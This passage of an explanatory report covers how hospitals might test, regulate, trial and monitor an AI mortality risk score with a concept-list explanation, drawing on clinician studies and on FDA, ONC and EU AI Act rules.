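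Critics argue that after-the-fact explanations only approximate the model. Cynthia Rudin argues that a completely faithful explanation would equal the model and could replace it. Boris Babic and colleagues call such explanations fool's gold because they satisfy a clinician's wish to question the model without improving understanding.

Hatherley and colleagues reply that doctors rely on their coworkers' explanations, which often don't match how the coworkers reached their judgements. They add that an approximate explanation can still help users predict how the model's output will change when the patient's data change. It can also help a clinician justify a decision when combined with information about how the developers built and tested the system. Explanations can cause overconfidence, but hospitals can reduce this by asking clinicians to make their own judgement before they see the model's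 prediction.

These are good arguments against dismissing an explanation only because it is approximate. But the comparison with colleagues is weaker than it looks, because a doctor can question a colleague further and learns over the years whose reasons to trust. The defence therefore depends heavily on its experimental evidence, which comes mainly from one study of radiologists.

In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration* (2024), Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues asked 113 radiologists to look for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays, seven of which had a lesion. About half the radiologists saw only an AI score, and the rest also saw a heatmap. Balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on X-rays with lesions and the accuracy on those without, was 79.1% with the score alone and 83.8% with the heatmap, a difference of 4.7 percentage points (95% confidence interval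 1.1 to 8.3).

Radiologists in both groups found 90.4% of the lesions, so the entire gain came from fewer false alarms. They wrongly reported a lesion in about 32% of the clear X-rays with the score alone and about 23% with the heatmap. This reduction matters because a false alarm can lead to an unnecessary CT scan.

| | Score alone | Score and heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Correct AI predictions accepted | 72.4% | 82.1% |
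| Wrong AI predictions rejected | 57.7% | 50.8% |
| Ordinary accuracy, from the formula | about 71% | about 79% |

In Senoner and colleagues' study, radiologists rejected a smaller share of wrong predictions with explanations than without. Hatherley and colleagues quote them as saying that experts with explanations were more likely to overrule wrong predictions, but that was true of 48 factory workers inspecting circuit boards in a companion experiment, who rejected 96.9% of wrong predictions with heatmaps and 86.4% without. The study therefore supports the claim that explanations can improve accuracy, but not that they help doctors find a model's errors.

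The seven-point fall may be due to chance. The AI was wrong about only five X-rays, so the two groups together made about 565 judgements of wrong predictions. Even if every judgement were independent, the margin of error on the difference would be about eight points. Senoner and colleagues report no significance test for the fall.

They suggest that the biased models in the study by Jabbour and colleagues reduced clinicians' trust, which could explain why explanations added only 1.5 points to accuracy. That is plausible, but clinicians in hospitals will also encounter models with systematic faults.

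Two of the AI's five errors were missed lesions, for which a heatmap may have nothing useful to highlight. An evidence trail could have the same weakness, since it can't list a finding the model didn't detect.

### Would clinicians learn from outcomes?

*Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) gives reasons to doubt that clinicians would gradually learn which outputs to ignore by seeing what happens to their patients. In the study, 105 physicians saw a series of 60 fictional patients with an invented disease. An AI had labelled half of the patients highly sensitive to a treatment and the other half barely sensitive. The physicians decided whether to treat each patient and immediately saw whether the patient recovered.

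The labels were meaningless, since 70% of patients in both groups recovered with treatment and 20% recovered without it. The physicians treated 89% of the "highly sensitive" patients and 56% of the others. They then rated the treatment's effectiveness at 69.5 out of 100 for the first group and 51 for the second, although the correct answer was 50 for both.

The physicians' own treatment choices shaped the evidence they saw. At those treatment rates, a physician would see about 19 treated patients recover in the "highly sensitive" group and about 12 in the other. A physician who remembered how many patients recovered in each group, but not how many were treated, would conclude that the labels were right.

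In a second experiment, with 118 other physicians, 70% of patients recovered with or without the treatment, so the correct effectiveness rating was zero. The physicians still rated the treatment's effectiveness at 67.6 for the "highly sensitive" patients and 47.2 for the others.

The physicians had no patient histories and only the labels to go on at first, so it was reasonable to start by following the AI. Vinas and colleagues also warn that the task was artificial. The labels described patients and did not explain a prediction, so applying the result to concept labels is an inference. But learning is harder on a ward in one important way, because a doctor who discharges a patient may never hear whether she died within 30 days. A hospital therefore shouldn't expect its clinicians to discover from experience that a concept is misleading. The hospital itself has to collect the outcomes and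 compare them with the concepts.

### Designing a fair test of an evidence trail

A fair test would show clinicians the same patients and risk scores with and without the trail. *Explainable artificial intelligence for trustworthy and human-centric healthcare* (Stan, Stiglic and Juarez, 2026) recommends keeping the predictions constant in this way and measuring how well people detect errors, when they accept and reject advice, how long they take and how much effort the task takes.

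A third group could see the score with a short statement of the model's accuracy. In *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening*, an experiment with 121 participants, listing each feature's contribution gave about the same sensitivity as showing performance figures for the AI (0.60 to 0.62). If a statement of accuracy works as well as an explanation, the explanation needs some other justification.

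A risk score is harder to prove wrong than a diagnosis. If the invented 74-year-old woman survives the month, her predicted risk of 18% was not necessarily too high. The researchers therefore need to create errors whose cause they know. They could add a sentence about a husband's palliative care to the notes of low-risk patients, run the model again and keep the cases in which the predicted risk rises enough to change a decision. The software then produces a trail that matches the wrong score, which would not happen if the researchers just typed in a higher number.

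In these experiments, clinicians should make an actual decision, such as whether to refer the patient to a palliative care team. Doctors outside the study should try the cases first to check that the errors are recognisable. *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI*, a simulation of intensive-care treatment, used this check and reported 93% agreement between the outside doctors and the study's own ratings of which recommendations were safe.

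**Planting wrong labels.** Errors in the score and errors in the trail need separate tests, because the right response differs.

| Score | Trail | What the clinician should do |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Correct labels | Accept the score |
| Right | A normal abdomen appears as "abnormal bowel sounds" | Accept the score and report the label |
| Wrong | The passage shows that the palliative care was the husband's | Reject the score |
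| Wrong | "Palliative care" appears with no passage | Check the chart, then reject the score |

The last row is the most important safety test because the label gives a convincing medical reason for a wrong score. Comparing it with the third row would also show how much seeing the source passage helps clinicians.

An experiment should show each patient's case with the trail to some clinicians and without it to others. Where possible, it should also show each case with a right score to some clinicians and a wrong score to others. *Eye-Tracking Evidence That Verifiable Explanations Support Visual Evidence Checking*, a study of AI advice on chest X-rays, always paired each X-ray with the same recommendation, whether right or wrong. Its results therefore can't fully separate the effect of a wrong recommendation from the effect of a difficult image.

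A controlled experiment may need many clinicians to measure the difference in rejection rates precisely. Suppose two groups of 24 clinicians each judge ten wrong predictions, and the rejection rate is about 50%. The margin of error on the difference between the groups is about nine percentage points if all the judgements are independent, and about 12 if judgements by the same clinician have a correlation of 0.1. With that correlation, reducing the margin to five points would take about 145 clinicians per group. Fewer would usually be needed if each clinician judged some patients with the trail and others without it.

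**Reporting the rates separately.** Suppose a model makes 1,000 predictions and 900 are correct. In this invented example, adding the trail raises accuracy and makes clinicians worse at rejecting errors:

| | Score alone | Score and trail |
|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions accepted | 720 of 900 (80%) | 810 of 900 (90%) |
| Wrong predictions rejected | 60 of 100 (60%) | 30 of 100 (30%) |
| Right decisions overall | 780 (78%) | 840 (84%) |
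| Wrong predictions followed | 40 | 70 |

The trail prevents 90 mistaken rejections but causes clinicians to follow 30 more wrong predictions. If following a wrong prediction does more than three times as much harm as rejecting a correct one, the trail does more harm than good even though it raises overall accuracy. With a model that is right 90% of the time, a one-point rise in the share of correct predictions accepted offsets a nine-point fall in the share of wrong predictions rejected. The more accurate the model, the less overall accuracy drops when clinicians miss a larger share of its wrong predictions.

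The number of planted errors can even change which display looks better. If half the predictions in the test were wrong and clinicians behaved as in the table, their accuracy would be 70% with the score alone and 60% with the trail. Researchers need plenty of errors to measure the rejection rate well, but clinicians who see too many may become more suspicious than they would be on a ward. Before the test, the hospital should decide the largest fall in the rejection rate it would accept, based on how a wrong decision would affect a patient.

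## Rules and trials before clinical use

Before a hospital uses a risk score with an evidence trail in patient care, it needs to know what the law requires and whether the software works on its own wards. In the United States, the legal requirements depend partly on the explanation. Some decision support software is exempt from regulation as a medical device, and one condition is that a health professional can review the basis for its recommendations.

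### What the FDA expects a clinician to be able to review

The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 took certain decision support software out of the legal definition of a medical device. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates devices, explains how it reads that exclusion in FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), issued on 29 January. Software falls outside the definition only if it meets all four of these criteria:

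1. It does not analyze medical images, signals from laboratory instruments, or patterns such as a heart tracing or continuous glucose readings.
2. It displays or analyzes medical information, such as symptoms, test results, discharge summaries or clinical guidelines.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional without replacing or directing that person's judgement.
4. It enables the professional to review the basis for the recommendations independently, and so not rely primarily on them.

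Software that fails any of the four criteria is a device, and its developer may need FDA clearance or approval before selling it. The FDA can choose not to enforce device requirements, which it calls enforcement discretion. It intends to do this when software offers a single recommendation because only one option is clinically appropriate, if the software otherwise meets the criteria. The guidance describes the FDA's current thinking and does not bind the agency or developers.

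To meet the independent-review criterion, the FDA recommends that developers disclose:

- the intended use, users and patients
- the inputs, how to obtain them, why they are relevant and what quality they need
- in plain language, how the developers built and validated the algorithm, including the data, the results of clinical studies and any patient groups in which performance is untested or variable
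- for each patient, the relevant information and what is unknown, such as a missing input

An evidence trail supplies only part of the last item. The FDA's example of software for following up mammograms shows what else a clinician needs. Its developers had trained the algorithm on 100,000 cases from ten sites, and its labelling stated the purpose, users and patient population. The FDA still classes the software as a device because it doesn't adequately disclose which information it takes from the record, give details such as how the cases were spread across sites, or show the key variables behind a recommendation. A ranked list of concepts would supply the missing variables but not the other two kinds of information.

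Software for urgent decisions fails the independent-review criterion however good its disclosure is, because the clinician is unlikely to have time to use it. The FDA reasons that automation bias, the tendency to over-rely on an automated suggestion, gets worse under time pressure. Its 2022 guidance had excluded urgent uses under the criterion on recommendations, according to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026). The limit now falls under the independent-review criterion, so it depends on whether the clinician can check the software's reasons. According to an article in National Law Review, "time-critical" could describe many health care settings.

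### Would a mortality score with a concept list be a device?

None of the FDA's examples is a 30-day mortality score based on a discharge note, but several come close.

| What the software predicts | How the FDA would treat it |
|---|---|
| Death and complications within 90 days and one year of a lung transplant, for planning before surgery | Enforcement discretion |
| Death during surgery or the hospital stay, from near-real-time measurements, to guide immediate escalation | Device |
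| Future cardiovascular events, from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test | Enforcement discretion |
| A cardiovascular event within 24 hours | Device |
| Hospitalization for heart failure, from data such as daily heart rate and blood pressure | Device |

CAST would probably meet the two criteria on inputs, since the FDA counts discharge summaries as medical information. A model that uses intensive-care measurements, like the one Yeo and colleagues explained, might not meet them, because the FDA treats hourly oxygen and heart rate readings as a pattern. Software that analyzes a pattern is a device, whatever explanation it gives.

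The other two criteria are harder to apply. A 30-day risk of death is a single specific output, so CAST would probably need enforcement discretion, as in the transplant example. That example involves planning and relies on published clinical evidence, whereas CAST relies on statistical patterns in one hospital's notes. Some of CAST's influential concepts, such as a soft abdomen, have no obvious link to death. Covington notes that the FDA has not addressed tools that use proprietary algorithms or emerging evidence instead of well-understood and accepted sources.

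How the hospital uses the score also matters. A doctor who uses the invented 74-year-old woman's 18% risk to consider a palliative care referral over the next few days has time to read the note. If the doctor uses the same score to decide whether she goes home this afternoon, the FDA might consider the decision time-critical. The heart-failure example suggests that a prediction about events after discharge can count as time-critical even before an emergency happens. A developer in this position would be wise to ask the FDA before relying on the exclusion.

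The independent-review criterion also gives developers an incentive to add a list of influential concepts, because the list can help their software avoid device regulation. But the FDA's guidance describes no test of whether the list is faithful to the model. The agency expects users to understand the information behind a recommendation, which they can't do if a code means the opposite of the patient's finding. If the developer decides that its software is not a device, though, there may be no FDA review to catch the wrong code. Hospitals should therefore ask for the removal tests and label audits themselves.

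### US certification rules are about to require less

A second set of US rules covers the electronic record systems in which many prediction models run. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) certifies these systems. Doctors and hospitals need certified systems to take part in a Medicare program that affects their payments, so almost every hospital has one.

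Under ONC's *Decision support interventions* (2025), certified systems have had to support "source attributes" for predictive tools since the start of 2025. These attributes describe how a tool was made and what it is for. HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) lists the intended use, out-of-scope uses, and descriptions of the training and test data, all of which users must be able to access on screen in plain language. A doctor could use them to learn that a model's training data came from a single hospital, which no evidence trail would reveal.

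ONC withdrew this requirement in its HTI-5 rule, published on 28 October 2026 and effective from 28 December. The rule removes every source-attribute requirement and the duty to manage the risks of predictive tools, according to Legal 500's *ONC’s HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026). TechTarget's *Industry groups weigh in on HTI-5 proposed rule* (2026) reports that the American Hospital Association had asked ONC to keep the decision support rules as they were.

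Developers may still have duties under customer contracts, FDA rules and nondiscrimination law, according to National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification* (2026). If a mortality score isn't a medical device, the contract may be the hospital's main way to get this information. The contract should require the developer to supply the old source attributes, the calibration results, the share of the score that comes from outside the named concepts, and notice of every update.

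### The EU's duties are still to come

The EU's AI Act sets its main requirements for "high-risk" systems, which generally include medical software that EU device law requires an outside body to assess. Article 13 requires developers to make these systems transparent enough for users to interpret their output, and to supply instructions that cover accuracy and limits. Under Article 14, developers must design the systems so that people can understand those limits, guard against automation bias and override the output. Article 26 requires the organization using a system to assign oversight to people with suitable training and authority. None of these articles requires a concept list or any other particular form of explanation.

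The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed these duties in July 2026 but did not change the wording of the three articles. The duties will apply from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices, and from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include emergency patient triage. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) cites problems with technical standards as one cause of the delay. Until the duties apply, developers must still comply with existing device law.

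The content of the duties could also change for medical devices. By 2 August 2027, the European Commission must specify where product law already gives equivalent protection, so that developers don't have to meet the same requirement twice. It may limit the articles on transparency and human oversight, among others, so a developer can't yet be sure which version of these requirements will apply to a mortality score.

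Patients have a separate right to an explanation under Article 86. It covers decisions with legal or similarly significant effects that a person believes have harmed their health, safety or rights. The organization must explain the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision, according to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 86 Right to Explanation of Individual Decision-Making*. But the European Commission's *Article 86* page confirms that the right applies only to systems listed in Annex III, so it would not cover a discharge mortality score that is high-risk only because it is a medical device. Even where the right applies, an evidence trail would not be enough, because it explains the score but not what the doctor decided or why.

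Two other changes affect hospitals sooner. Under the European Union's revised rule on staff training, developers and users of AI must take measures to help their staff understand it, but need not guarantee any particular level of understanding. The EU also now lets developers and hospitals process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, to detect and correct bias when this is strictly necessary and no other data would do. This could make it easier to check whether a model's errors or artifact subtraction affect some groups of patients more than others.

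### Running the model silently

Complying with these rules would not show that the score is accurate at a particular hospital. A silent trial can test this without affecting care, because the treating clinicians don't see the output. The hospital stores each new patient's score and trail, and analysts later compare the scores with the patients' outcomes.

A silent trial reveals problems that are hard to see in old records, especially problems of timing. A research database contains finished discharge notes, but on a busy ward the doctor may complete the note after the patient has left. A model that needs the whole note would then produce its score too late to influence the discharge. The trial has to store exactly what the model received when it calculated the score, because a later copy of the record could contain information added afterward.

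Performance can also fall sharply for unexpected reasons. *The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) tested a model that detects blocked kidneys in infants with hydronephrosis, a swelling of the kidney. Its AUROC fell from 0.90 in development to 0.50 in the silent trial, no better than guessing. The new patients differed in age and in which kidney was affected, and the image format had changed. After the team corrected these problems, the AUROC was between 0.85 and 0.91 in two further sets of silent-trial patients. Clinicians did not see the predictions, so the trial could not measure how they would use explanations of them.

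The length of a silent trial depends on how many patients have the outcome. In CAST's data, 3.7% of patients died within 30 days of discharge. To observe 100 deaths, a hospital would need about 2,700 discharges and another month of follow-up. If the model predicted exactly 100 deaths and 100 patients died, the 95% limits on the ratio of observed to predicted deaths would run from about 0.82 to 1.21, so the model could still be overestimating or underestimating risk by about a fifth. With 400 deaths among 10,800 discharges, the limits would narrow to about 0.91 and 1.10.

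Large errors show up much sooner. If the model gives those 2,700 patients an average risk of 12%, it predicts 324 deaths. If only 100 die, the hospital can be sure that the scores are too high. It can then recalibrate the model on these patients and test the new scores on the next group.

Reviewers can check the stored trails in the same period. They should be clinicians who aren't treating the patients. They should compare each displayed row with the chart as it stood when the software ran, and record important findings that the trail left out. If 4% of rows are false, each trail has five rows, and the errors are independent, about 18% of patients have at least one false row (1 − 0.96⁵). The 18% figure is closer to what a clinician on the ward would notice.

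Before the trial starts, the hospital should decide whether reviewers will tell the treating team if a stored result shows that a patient is in immediate danger. It should count such cases separately, because acting on them means the trial is no longer silent for those patients.

### Showing the score to a few clinicians

The next step is a small live study, in which clinicians see the output and can ignore it. DECIDE-AI, a reporting guideline that Vasey, Nagendran and colleagues published in 2022, covers this stage. Researchers who follow it report how the software fitted into the work, how often users agreed with it and why they departed from its advice, what errors and harms occurred, how easy it was to use, and whether anyone changed the software during the study. The guideline doesn't set a passing standard, so researchers can follow it in full and still conclude that the software is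 unsafe.

The software should log when a clinician opens an evidence trail, which passages they read and whether their decision changes afterwards. Recording a provisional decision before the score appears makes it possible to detect a change. If clinicians see 600 scores, open 90 trails and report a wrong concept in nine of them, the hospital can't conclude that 10% of all trails contain an error. Clinicians may have opened the trails that already looked doubtful, and may have missed some errors in them. The hospital needs a reviewer to check a random sample of the other 510 trails.

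The log may also show that clinicians change their decisions after seeing the score but rarely open the trail. In that case, the explanation has little effect, and improving the concept labels won't help patients much. The hospital might do better to show the source passages by default or remove the trail.

### What clinicians said about a score in daily use

Some problems appear only once a tool is in routine use. CARES-ML predicts death within 30 days of surgery and stays of more than 24 hours in intensive care. Singapore General Hospital has used it routinely in its electronic record system since 2023. Thai (2026) reports on 27 interviews, conducted between February and August 2025, with nurses and clinicians who had used it at the hospital's preoperative clinic.

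They thought CARES-ML was promising for ambiguous cases but added little in routine ones. The HIV clinicians and cardiologists said something similar about explanations, and several of them would open one only when a score surprised them. This also means that clinicians would rely on the software most when they are least certain of their own judgement, which is probably when a wrong explanation is hardest to recognize.

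Participants distrusted the score partly because they could not see what went into it, and a concept list could help with this. But they also said there was little evidence at the time about how the score affected patients' outcomes, and no explanation of an individual prediction can provide that evidence.

The score also came without clear instructions for acting on it. Participants described the risk output as generic and saw using it as more a matter of procedure than of patient care. An evidence trail might make this worse if it suggests causes that nobody can act on. For example, "secondary malignancy" in the invented woman's trail does not show the discharging doctor whether to call the palliative care team, arrange a home visit or do nothing.

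Unclear roles and professional hierarchy also left users without a sense of responsibility for acting on the score. For example, a nurse might see a high risk and assume that the anesthesiologist will act, while the anesthesiologist assumes that the surgeon already has. The same problem would affect error reporting. A clinician who spots a false "palliative care" label needs to know whom to tell, and that person needs the authority to have it corrected.

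The interviews can't show how common these problems are or whether they harmed anyone. Staff in a preoperative clinic may also use a score differently from staff on a discharge ward. CARES-ML's users had a fragmented display and inconsistent training, and adding a list of concepts to a screen that already takes too much effort to use could leave them worse off.

Before launch, a hospital can write down who receives each score, what that person should consider doing above each cut-off, how soon, and who covers when they are away. If the clinicians can't agree on any action that would depend on the score, the hospital has little reason to display it.

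Acting on a prediction can harm the patient. Clinicians in *Healthcare professionals' perspectives on the utility of chronic postsurgical pain prediction profiles* warned that patients could be excluded from surgery if they were known to have a high risk of lasting pain. They also thought the predictions could aid reflection and make care more personal. Similarly, an accurate mortality score could prompt a timely conversation about a patient's wishes, or lead staff to give up on treatment the patient wants.

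### Comparing patients' care with and without the trail

A comparative trial tests whether the software improves care. Manz, Parikh and colleagues (2020) ran one at a US cancer center, using a machine learning model that predicts death. Their intervention gave clinicians lists of high-risk patients, weekly emails about how often they and their peers held conversations about patients' goals and wishes, and text message reminders. Clinicians held these conversations in 15.2% of encounters with high-risk patients with the intervention and 3.6% without it.

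This effect is large, but the trial measured the intervention as a whole, and the reminders might have worked nearly as well with a simpler way of choosing patients. Neither this trial nor the silent trial of the kidney model tested a concept-level explanation, such as a list of clinical reasons beside each score. To find out what an evidence trail adds, a hospital has to compare the score alone with the score and trail, in addition to any comparison between the score and usual care.

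In such a trial, the hospital would do better to randomize clinicians or wards than individual patients. A doctor who has learned from one patient's trail that the model misreads family history will remember it with the next patient, even if that patient's trail is hidden. The price is a larger study. Suppose researchers expect the trail to raise the share of suitable patients referred to palliative care from 10% to 15%. With patients randomized individually, they would need about 690 in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If they randomize doctors who see 50 such patients each, and patients of the same doctor are only slightly alike (a correlation of 0.02), the number roughly doubles:

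$$\text{design effect} = 1 + (m-1)\rho = 1 + 49 \times 0.02 = 1.98$$

Here $m$ is the number of patients per doctor and $\rho$ is the correlation.

More referrals to palliative care are an improvement only if the patients benefit from them, so the researchers should also count referrals that the palliative care team considers unnecessary and ask patients or families about the care they received. Deaths within 30 days would be a poor outcome measure, because palliative care aims mainly to relieve symptoms and respect patients' wishes.

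A live trial also can't replace the experiments with planted errors. Wrong scores with convincing explanations may be too rare on a ward for a trial to measure how often clinicians catch them, and researchers can't ethically plant them in real patients' care.

### Monitoring after launch

A model can deteriorate without any change to its code. For example, if the hospital reworded the line in its discharge form that records independent walking, CAST's three mobility latents might stop activating. One of them lowers the logit by an average of 0.19 when active. Losing it would raise a typical patient's predicted risk from 10% to 11.8%, even though the patient had not changed, and losing all three could raise it further.

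Monitoring the inputs and concepts would reveal this within days. The hospital could track how often each influential latent is active and investigate any sudden change. Detecting the problem from patient outcomes would take much longer. At a hospital with 1,000 discharges a month, about 37 patients would die within 30 days, and that number could easily vary by 12 in either direction by chance. A 20% rise in deaths relative to the predictions would mean about seven extra deaths in a month, too few to distinguish from chance. Over six months, it would mean about 44 extra deaths, which exceeds the chance variation of about 29.

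Once clinicians act on a score, they can change the outcomes used to check it, which can make an accurate model look wrong. Suppose the model predicts an average 30% risk of death for 100 heart-failure patients, and closer follow-up prevents ten of the 30 expected deaths. Only 20 patients die, so the model appears to have overestimated their risk. If the hospital then recalibrates the scores downward, similar patients could fall below the cut-off for the closer follow-up that prevented those deaths. Analysts therefore need to know which patients received extra care because of the score, and should keep the silent-trial results as a baseline.

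The hospital should also count reports of wrong labels, overridden scores and trails that nobody opens, and break the results down by ward and patient group. Complaints may fall because clinicians have stopped looking at the explanations.

Under the AI Act, providers of high-risk systems will need a plan for monitoring them after sale. The European Union no longer intends to impose a standard template for these plans. Instead, the Commission must publish guidance and a voluntary template by 2 September 2027.

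### The order of the checks

Checks that could force a change to the model should come before checks that require the finished model. For example, developers should check whether the model uses scan results to predict the scan before they pay clinicians to audit 300 labels, because fixing that problem could make the audit useless. Cheaper checks should also come before more expensive ones, and the score should not affect any patient's care until it has passed the checks that don't involve patients.

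| Check | Who does it | Result that should stop the process |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Define the patients, outcome, decision and person responsible | Clinicians who will use the score, with hospital managers | No decision would depend on the score, or nobody will take responsibility for it |
| 2. Review the data and concepts during development | Clinicians and data scientists | The model uses information that is unavailable at the time of the decision |
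| 3. Test accuracy and calibration on local records, overall and by patient group | A statistician independent of the developers | After recalibration, predictions are no better than giving everyone the average risk, or are unsafe for one group |
| 4. Test whether the score depends on the listed concepts | Developers, with an outside analyst repeating the test | Removing the listed concepts changes the score no more than removing comparable ones, or most of the score comes from unnamed information |
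| 5. Audit labels and codes | At least two clinicians who did not write them | An influential label has the opposite meaning, or the error rate exceeds the agreed limit |
| 6. Test clinicians' decisions with planted errors | Researchers, with clinicians like the future users | The trail reduces rejection of wrong scores by more than the agreed limit |
| 7. Run a silent trial | The hospital's data team and clinicians not treating the patients | Scores arrive too late, calibration fails, or too many displayed rows are false |
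| 8. Run a small live study | The clinical team, with an independent safety reviewer | The score or trail contributes to serious harm, or staff can't fit it into their work |
| 9. Run a comparative trial | Independent researchers | Care gets worse, or does not improve enough to justify the risks and effort |
| 10. Monitor routine use | A named clinician and the data team | Inputs, calibration or error reports move outside limits set in advance |

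Researchers can run the planted-error experiment while the silent trial collects outcomes, because the experiment needs no live data. A hospital using a model for a low-stakes purpose, such as choosing whom to phone first after discharge, might reasonably go from the small live study to monitored use without a full comparative trial. It should not skip that trial if staff might withhold treatment because of a score.

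The hospital should set the limits in the table before it sees the results. Otherwise a team that has spent two years on a model will be tempted to accept whatever error rate it found.

After a failure, the hospital can sometimes keep part of the system. If the scores are accurate but the trail contains reversed codes or makes clinicians worse at rejecting errors, the hospital can hide the trail and keep testing the score. It would then have to recheck the legal position, because the FDA's mammography example suggests that software which doesn't show its key variables may fail the independent-review criterion. If the score is badly calibrated or depends on leaked information, the hospital should show neither the score nor the trail, however good the trail is.

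Updates raise the question of how many checks to repeat. The answer depends on which part changed:

| Change | Checks to repeat |
|---|---|
| Correcting the wording or code of a label | An audit of that label, plus a check that the new text appears correctly |
| Recalibrating the scores | Calibration on new patients, cut-offs, and any risks shown in percentage points |
| Retraining the prediction layers with the same dictionary | Accuracy, calibration, removal tests and a new silent trial, plus an audit of labels that have become influential |
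| Retraining the autoencoder | All checks from the third onward |
| Changing a note template or adding a hospital | Concept activity, local accuracy and calibration, a sample of trails, and a silent trial |

Retraining the autoencoder requires the most work. The labels need a new audit, and in CAST, retraining also changes which artifacts the software subtracts, so the developer has to retrain the prediction layers and the scores will change. The hospital may be able to shorten the planted-error experiment if the display is the same and the new error rates are no higher.

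Updates will also have legal consequences under the EU's AI Act. High-risk systems already on the market when the Act's duties begin are generally exempt until their design changes significantly, and the developer must then comply in full. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed. The Act does not make clear whether retraining the dictionary counts as a significant change when the screen stays the same, so a developer should get advice before releasing a retrained dictionary.

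The hospital should store each score with the versions of the model, dictionary and labels that produced it. Otherwise, someone investigating a patient's care a year later could see corrected labels that the patient's doctor never saw. The hospital also needs to keep the previous version ready to restore, and someone on duty must have the authority to switch the display off.
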